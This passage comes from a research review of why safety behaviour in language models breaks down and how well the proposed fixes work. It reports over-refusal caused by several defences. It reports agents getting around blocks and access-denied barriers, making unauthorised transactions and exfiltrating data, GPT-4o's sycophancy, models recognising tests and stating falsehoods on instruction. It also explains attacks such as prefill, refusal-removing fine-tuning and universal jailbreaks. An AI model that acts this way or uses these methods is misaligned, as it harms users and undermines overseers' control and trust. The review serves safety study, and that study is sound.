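A model with two weights shows how this works. Let u be an ordinary weight and v a safety-critical one, both starting at zero, and let the loss on the new task be −u − uv. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

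du/dt = 1 + v

dv/dt = u

At the start u is zero, so the first step does not change v. After that, u grows roughly as t, so v grows as t²/2. If the harm to safety is ½λv², where λ is how sensitive safety is to v, the harm grows as λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the change in v by four and the harm by sixteen.

The general result has the same form. Early in training, the harm grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where γ is the strength of the coupling. Safety could therefore look intact for a while and then fail quickly. Removing the dangerous part of the first update would not prevent this, because the danger appears later. If the first step already points into the sensitive directions, the harm grows as t² from the start.

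The paper calls the decline inevitable, but that holds only under its conditions, and nobody has shown that real fine-tuning meets the third. Its experiments did not measure γ, because calculating it takes too much computation for large models, and did not plot harm against training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested. They did confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, which agrees with the Fisher measurements by Guo and colleagues.

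The experiments also compared each model's total change in weights with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally larger for harmful datasets than for benign ones. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relation to harm. It can only be calculated after fine-tuning, so it is more useful for explaining damage than for predicting it. On the paper's five-point scale, Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, although the paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only to 1.38.

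Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusal far less sensitive to small changes in most layers. By the local formula, this should greatly reduce λ and with it the harm, yet benign fine-tuning still removed most refusals. The formula may not apply to steps as large as theirs, or the measured sensitivity may have been low only because the models were almost certain to refuse.

### Predictions about scale and safety data

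| Theory | Larger models | More safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | No direct prediction | Attacks need longer prompts, but the length grows only with log 1/α |
| Superficial alignment | No direct prediction | Quality and variety matter more than quantity |
| Elasticity | Faster loss of alignment | Slower loss according to the theorem, faster loss in the experiments |
| Rebound and driving forces | No direct prediction | Varied answers make alignment harder to undo |
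| Curvature | No direct prediction | Not enough without control over how fine-tuning proceeds |

None of these theories gives a reason to expect that scale alone will make safety behaviour robust. Elasticity predicts that larger models will be less robust, and Ji and colleagues found faster initial declines in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But the Qwen models had only 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested eight larger open models and found no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusal, so elasticity's prediction remains open for frontier systems.

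The evidence on more safety data is mixed, showing neither a steady benefit nor a steady penalty. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on random benign examples, the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples ended up safer than the released model, but the version with 256 ended up less safe. If there were a strong rebound, the version with the most safety training should have ended up least safe. When they used selected examples instead of random ones, that version did slightly worse than the released model.

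Qwen3 4B gave far fewer unsafe answers after training on school mathematics. This result rules out the strongest versions of two theories: that all fine-tuning pulls a model back towards unsafe behaviour, and that all fine-tuning bends the model's path into the safety-critical weights. If either were true, no benign dataset could improve safety. Both effects may still be real, but what the new data teaches can outweigh them.

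## Attempts to make safety behaviour more robust

Researchers have tried to fix many of these weaknesses, and their results help test explanations of why the weaknesses occur. If refusal fails because it depends on the first few tokens of an answer, extending it further into the answer should prevent failures, including kinds that the new training did not cover. A fix that helps only with the cases used in training is weaker evidence for an explanation, because the model may have just learned those cases. Fixes can also cause over-refusal. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals made it resist harmful past-tense requests, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests.

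Safeguard classifiers protect a service without changing the model, so anyone who runs the model without them loses the protection.

### Protection later in the answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) trained models to return to refusing after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this training by giving models longer openings of harmful answers and checking whether they broke off to refuse within the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The protection faded as the openings got longer.

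The deeper training helped less against other attacks. One automated method of rewriting prompts succeeded 94% of the time against the specially trained Gemma and 92% against the ordinary one. Fifty steps of benign fine-tuning on Alpaca also cut the specially trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the researchers supplied the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues had found that the deeper training reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning. Both results may hold, because the Alpaca test combined fine-tuning with supplying the start of the answer.

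Any-Depth Alignment does not change the model's weights. At regular intervals, software inserts the template markers that normally open the model's turn into its answer, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If a refusal appears there, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests when the first 100 tokens of its answer were supplied, but with this check it refused over 95% even when 500 were supplied. The check worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

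These results fit the earlier finding that models compute part of the refusal decision at the template tokens. They also suggest that a model can still recognise harm in an answer it is continuing.

In a second version, a simple classifier reads the activations at the inserted markers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It caught nearly all harmful answers in every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack from over 50% to 2%. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning it still caught more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 supplied tokens, and after harmful fine-tuning about 90%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, in addition to the 14.0% that Gemma refused by itself.

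This version generalises well, but it is in effect a safeguard classifier that reads the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues describe the signal as the model's innate sense of safety, but they trained the classifier on 10,000 harmful conversations, so some of its performance may come from those examples. None of the three types of attack they tested was designed to evade the classifier.

### An explicit decision before the answer

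Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instead accept that the start of an answer largely determines the rest, and train the model to use that start to decide explicitly whether to comply. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. In the main version, the model earned a reward of 1 if its final label was correct and it wrote a reply, and 0 otherwise, so the training needed no judge model. The next table compares the original and trained models. The first five rows give the share of safe answers, and the last two give over-refusal.

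| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AdvBench requests, familiar attacks | 54.5% | 98.8% | 49.2% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench requests, familiar attacks | 62.5% | 99.5% | 52.5% | 97.6% |
| MultiBreak, unfamiliar attacks | 59.8% | 96.6% | 23.8% | 97.6% |
| CoSafe, unfamiliar attacks | 84.9% | 98.4% | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| MHJ, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
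| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The training carried over almost completely to two unfamiliar sets of attacks, but much less to attacks written by people. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, although over-refusal roughly doubled in Llama and more than tripled in Qwen. Some of the added safety may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. Ability scores hardly changed, but the researchers ran those tests without the chat template or the new answer format, so they did not test whether the format itself does any harm.

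The researchers replaced the label to test whether it controls the reply. When they set it to "refuse", even untrained models always replied safely, which supports the idea that early text steers the rest. When they set it to "comply", the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed more than the choice of label.

When the researchers forced a "refuse" label and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the protection still weakened as the supplied text grew longer. Llama's safety declined gradually, while the trained Qwen model soon did little better than the untrained one. All these tests used scripted attacks, so the results do not show how the models would fare against someone who adapts to the new format.

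### Reasons instead of stock refusals

A model that learns only from example answers has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policy and trains it to recall and apply the relevant parts before answering. If mismatched generalisation is the problem, this should help with cases outside the training data. OpenAI reported that the method increased resistance to jailbreaks, reduced over-refusal and improved generalisation to unfamiliar cases.

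Later tests show that the method does not remove sensitivity to wording. OpenAI also used the method to train its downloadable gpt-oss models, and gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to over half of the harmful requests disguised as literary or scholarly ones. Zhang and colleagues found that starting gpt-oss's reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer brought its refusal rate on AdvBench below 10%. The first test is more informative, because a supplied opening may leave the model no chance to reason before answering. Neither test included the same model trained without the policy, so they don't show how much the method helped.

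Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of giving reasons. They split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. The table gives the share of requests the models answered.

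| Model | Safety examples | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

Leaving out the stock statement made both models answer far more of the harmless requests, but also a few more harmful ones. Llama answered 60% of the XSTest requests when the statement came at the end of the training answers, compared with 39% when it came at the beginning. It also answered more of these requests when the explanations named the harmful act (80%) than when they were general (66%). Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals lead models to rely on superficial cues, such as alarming words.

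But removing those refusals did not make the models harder to jailbreak. Across four tests, the average attack success rate for Llama was 20% with reasons only and 21% with both parts. For Mistral, the rates were 15% and 16%. The stock phrase therefore seems to cause over-refusal, but it does not seem to be a major cause of weakness against attacks.

### Changing the weights that refusal depends on

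Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's weights, so another remedy is to spread it more widely. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, do this in four steps:

1. Find the neurons whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless requests.
2. Switch off the most important of them.
3. Train the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, switching off more of these neurons as training proceeds.
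4. Switch all the neurons back on at the end.

The model is trained on 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples, and has to learn to refuse without relying on the neurons chosen in the first step. If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated in a few neurons, the trained model should also resist attacks other than the removal of those neurons. The table shows two tests of this. In the first, the researchers removed a refusal direction and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. In the second, they measured the attack success rate on ten kinds of rewritten request, including role play and appeals to authority.

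| Model | Direction removed, before | Direction removed, after | Rewritten requests, before | Rewritten requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.09 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The training data contained no examples of the ten rewriting methods, so the improvement on them is transfer. Its cause is less certain, because any extra safety training might have produced it. For Gemma, the researchers tested that possibility against an attack that removes safety neurons. The harmfulness score was 0.71 originally, 0.52 after the same training with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off and 0.23 with the full method. The concentration of safety behaviour in particular neurons therefore matters for that attack. The published comparison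 does not include the same control for rewritten requests.

Another result suggests that a model can resist rewording while its refusals still depend on a small group of neurons. Circuit breakers, one of the defences that Klerings and colleagues tested, lowered Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on the rewritten requests to 16.1%, slightly better than the new method. But they barely helped against another way of removing safety neurons, where the score was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the original model.

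The training seems to have had only small side effects. Changes in scores on the MMLU knowledge test ranged from −3.2 to +0.7 points, and over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4%. However, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured over-refusal on 100 XSTest prompts after training on the other 150, so the models had seen very similar cases. The researchers also excluded harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they considered.

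A related idea is to leave the safety behaviour where it is but make it less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates how to change the weights without computing a gradient. It moves the weights θ a small distance β in a random direction v and in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

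g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

Suppose the model has a single weight, with v = 1 and β = 0.1. If the loss is 0.9 when the weight is raised by 0.1 and 0.5 when it is lowered by 0.1, then g = (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2, so training lowers the weight. Because the method measures the model's performance at nearby weight settings, it should favour regions where small changes to the weights do little damage.

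Adding zeroth-order training on selected layers after ordinary safety training produced mostly small gains. The main test was quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Heavy quantisation raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on HarmBench from 10.7% to 25.7%. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, the quantised model's rate was 14.7%, and the extra stage lowered it to 12.3%. Without quantisation, the extra stage made almost no difference (6.7% before and 7.0% after). When Llama Guard was the judge, the gain under heavy quantisation was larger, from 25.0% to 17.7%.

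The stage added about 13% to the training time and had little effect on ability. But Liu and colleagues tested only quantisation and random noise in the weights and activations, not benign fine-tuning, which moves the weights in consistent directions. They did not measure over-refusal either.

### Protection during later fine-tuning

A company that controls the fine-tuning can also protect refusal while the model learns its new task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared safety-trained and base models to find 50 "safety tokens", such as "cannot", that safety training makes more likely in answers to harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they penalise changes in the probabilities of these tokens:

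total loss = task loss + 3 × divergence on the safety tokens

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful.

| Task | HarmBench ASR, ordinary | HarmBench ASR, protected | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

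The method also worked on three other models, though it did not fully preserve the original behaviour of Qwen, which had a starting rate of 7.0%. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate only to 8.0%, so there was little damage to prevent, and the protected model was 2.3 points less accurate at the task. The results are good evidence that the method protects against harmful data, but weak evidence about the benign fine-tuning that companies usually do.

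The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that a few tokens matter most. On the news task, a penalty on every token in the vocabulary left the attack success rate at 73.0%, and restricting it to the safety tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The penalty uses the original model as its reference, but that model's probabilities shift when it is given a harmful example. Adding a second reference that is not given the user's request produced the largest drop, to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues do not report over-refusal, which matters because the method preserves the probability of refusal words.

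They also tested Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first five tokens, which had worked well in 2024. It left Qwen at 80.0% on HarmBench after the mathematics training, and the model solved only 56.0% of the problems. The constraint therefore does not work well in every setting, although the data, models and settings differed between the studies, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own.

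If the loss of refusal is a kind of forgetting, methods that help networks remember old tasks should prevent it. *Unforgotten Safety* adapts six of them. Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to estimate how important each weight is to safety, and penalises changes to important weights more heavily. Dark experience replay instead keeps a store of harmful requests along with the safe model's logits z, and trains the new model to reproduce them:

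total loss = task loss + λ × ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here f(x) is the new model's logits on a stored request x. All the methods gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning, with both benign and poisoned data. Replay did best across three tasks and three model families.

The benefit of replay is only limited evidence for the forgetting explanation. Replay keeps training the model to refuse, so it would help restore refusals regardless of what had weakened them. When the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the model also learns to comply with harmful requests, so forgetting is not the whole explanation.

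None of these methods works against someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it without them. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant for that case. *Unforgotten Safety* describes two methods from 2024, TAR and Booster, which simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the model to counteract it. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat them. Such a safeguard may therefore fail against fine-tuning that differs only slightly from what its developers simulated.

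### Earlier intervention, in pretraining

If safety training mostly controls how a model uses what it already knows, a more lasting remedy is to change what it learns in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help with biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

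Filtering doesn't depend on refusal, so rewording or translating a request should not recover knowledge that the model lacks. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. The method also suits only harms that require specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without any rare facts, and removing everything useful to a fraudster would also remove much ordinary knowledge of business and persuasion.

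Developers can also add material to the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well lowered a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after the usual later training but did not disappear. This fits the view that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects among them. However, the test measured choices in described situations, not refusal of harmful requests.

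### Which improvements carry over

The next table compares the evidence on transfer. "Not tested" refers to the experiments described above.

| Remedy | New wordings or attacks | Later fine-tuning | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trained later into the answer | Little gain against automated rewriting | Weak after 50 benign steps | Protection fades with length |
| Classifier on inserted markers | Large gain | Mostly survives | Does not change the model |
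| Explicit decision first | Large gain, smaller against people | Not tested | Much more over-refusal |
| Reasons without stock refusals | Almost no change | Not tested | Slightly more harmful answers |
| Refusal spread over more neurons | Large gain | Not tested | Over-refusal test resembles the training data |
| Zeroth-order training | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly small gains |
| Penalty on safety tokens | Not tested | Large gain with harmful data | Over-refusal not measured |
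| Filtered pretraining data | Knowledge is missing in any wording | Strong resistance | Covers only some harms |

The remedies that carried over best to new prompts were having the model assess the request explicitly, monitoring its internal signs of harm, and making refusal depend on more of the network. The success of each is some evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Adding refusals to fix one known weakness has worked less well, including in the experiments on grammar.

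Transfer to other languages is harder to judge, and recalibration for low-resource languages sometimes needed examples in the target language. A company that controls the fine-tuning can replay safety examples, penalise drift or, as with emergent misalignment, retrain the model on good data. Filtering is the only method here with strong evidence that it works against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safety behaviour, and it works by removing knowledge from the model rather than making it more inclined to refuse.

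## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers ran on their own machines. A product such as ChatGPT or Claude also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) and usually safeguard classifiers. These additions can hide a weakness in the model or cause failures of their own. The public evidence on products comes from system cards (documents reporting a developer's safety tests when it releases a model), companies' accounts of failures, and outside testers.

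### Tests with the classifiers switched off

Developers run many of their published tests on the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the company's production classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without its additional production safeguards. These results are therefore closer to the laboratory experiments than to what customers encounter.

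There are exceptions. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. It also ran its test conversations about self-harm and violence with a system in place that combines warning signs from several conversations.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. Those safeguards also block some harmless requests. A comparison of refusals through the two products would therefore show different levels of caution, even though the trained model is the same.

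### Gains and losses between versions

Leading models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of such requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, so the share of harmful responses fell by more than half.

Later versions have not improved steadily. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer exchanges, Opus 5.5 responded more safely on biological weapons but less safely on surveillance and influence operations, so an overall average would hide changes in both directions.

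Some of the losses may be a side effect of reducing unnecessary refusals. As a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. By contrast, Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

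Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, improved on most other measures but also became slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks, which supply the opening of the model's answer. The idea of shallow safety alignment is based on this weakness.

On one of OpenAI's safety tests, scores rose from 97.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*. Mowshowitz considered 99.8% too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring. GPT-6 Astra later resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless requests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

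A new version of a model can evidently lack robustness that the previous one had. One possible reason is that training for other purposes can weaken refusal, as in the fine-tuning experiments, but developers change the data, the rewards and sometimes the intended refusal policy all at once, which makes the cause hard to identify. The cards also give little information about differences between languages. OpenAI groups Astra's refusal tests by subject and type of attack, not by language, so the joint multilingual exercise on two open models remains a rare official comparison between languages.

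### Caution that depends on the prompt

Part of a product's good behaviour comes from its system prompt. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt made both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared claude.ai with direct access to the model without a system prompt. A company that builds a product on these models with a different system prompt may lose some of that benefit.

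OpenAI measured a similar effect in simulated workplaces, where models used email, sales and project-management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must ask the user before acting. The table shows the share of runs with each bad outcome.

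| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

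Sol's caution depended heavily on the policy, which cut its unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. Astra did better overall without the policy than Sol did with it, so Astra's training seems to have made it careful without a reminder. But OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow this kind of policy, so these tasks may be fairly similar to its training data.

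OpenAI built two other tests only after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model had just blocked a command and told the tested model not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the barrier was part of the working environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

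Both models complied much more often when a message explicitly stated what they must not do. The situations also differed in other ways, and most of those in the second test were low-stakes. Even so, Astra's perfect score on one kind of barrier poorly predicted its behaviour at another.

Text in the prompt can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow system-prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

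### Grok's altered instructions

The best-known failure of this kind occurred on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the xAI model that answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI published its explanation on 12 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. xAI said it identified these lines by testing the prompt with different parts removed. In its account, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

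xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and switched off Grok's public replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It then removed the old instructions and restructured the system. The company said the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to change how Grok behaved in public, and deleting them was enough to correct it. This looks like competing objectives, with an instruction to match a thread's tone overriding the training against hate speech. But xAI's is the only detailed account of the cause. A few days earlier, the company had also added a line to Grok's published prompt, instructing it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed that line on 8 July. Some users were also deliberately provoking Grok. Outsiders cannot separate these influences,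 or tell whether the same instructions would have affected another company's model as strongly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o case, the model's training changed. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

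By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI combined the changes in one update, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

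Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update anyway. Afterwards it said it would add such tests and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

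The update resembles emergent misalignment in that a change in what training rewarded affected conversations on many subjects, but the mechanism is probably simpler. The ratings covered the whole range of ordinary conversation and rewarded agreement directly, so the model did not have to generalise from a narrow set of examples.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

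OpenAI did not establish a cause for the decline. The mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues would predict it if the conversation keeps supplying evidence for a different kind of character. Long conversations also give a user more attempts to break the safety behaviour, and the model's later answers may tend to stay consistent with its earlier ones.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its newest model was over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations. It later tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users who keep up pressure and react to what the model writes. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) includes the same kind of simulation.

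The score in the Astra simulations is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. This is a weak measure of safety over a whole conversation. If 99% of messages are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99^50). The average also doesn't show whether failures come late in a conversation. To show that, OpenAI would have to report the failure rate at each point in the conversation.

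A change in scoring can also look like a change in the model. In multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos Preview gave an appropriate response 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. But *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, attributes the improvement to updated graders, so the 30-point gap is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is safer than Opus 4.6.

### Tests by outsiders

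The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that defeating safeguards had become much harder in some areas. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

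Protection varied between companies and between kinds of harmful request, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. The result describes whole systems, including any classifiers, so it shows that a determined company can make its product harder to misuse, but not that the model's own safety training became forty times more robust.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. Over ten attempts, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons at least once could be as high as 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% for Gemini, but it would be lower if the successes are concentrated in a few requests.

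Repeated attempts also matter in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, with Astra's safeguards enabled, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but the remaining risk looks much higher in the second, which measures the chance of any success across 15 attempts.

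Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It also does private work for AI laboratories, and says that a conflict-of-interest policy keeps this work separate from the public results (Gray Swan, 2026).

### How tests and incidents come to notice

Developers decide what to test, and the choice can favour the newest model. OpenAI built its main set of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all requests, independently. On a test containing only the requests the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, although the two are equally safe.

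OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and that its fixed set of jailbreaks was designed to defeat earlier models. Half of those jailbreaks came from an attacker model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This guards against memorisation, but the set is still biased against older models. Attackers that adapt to each model give a fairer comparison. Astra also did better than its predecessors against these attackers, which differed considerably from those in its training.

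A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so good results may now be weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Simple mistakes can also make test scores wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly.

Even when a reported improvement is real, researchers can rarely trace it to a single cause. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at every stage, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Without versions of the model that each leave out one change, nobody can tell which changes made it more robust, or whether any of them would help another developer.

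Public incidents are also a biased sample. Grok's posts were visible to everyone on X, and the GPT-4o update affected so many people that complaints accumulated within days. A model that became less careful only in Yoruba, or only after the hundredth message of a private conversation, could go unnoticed for months. The two cases show that small changes can alter a product's behaviour widely, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens, because nobody counts the updates that caused no visible trouble or the failures that no one reported.
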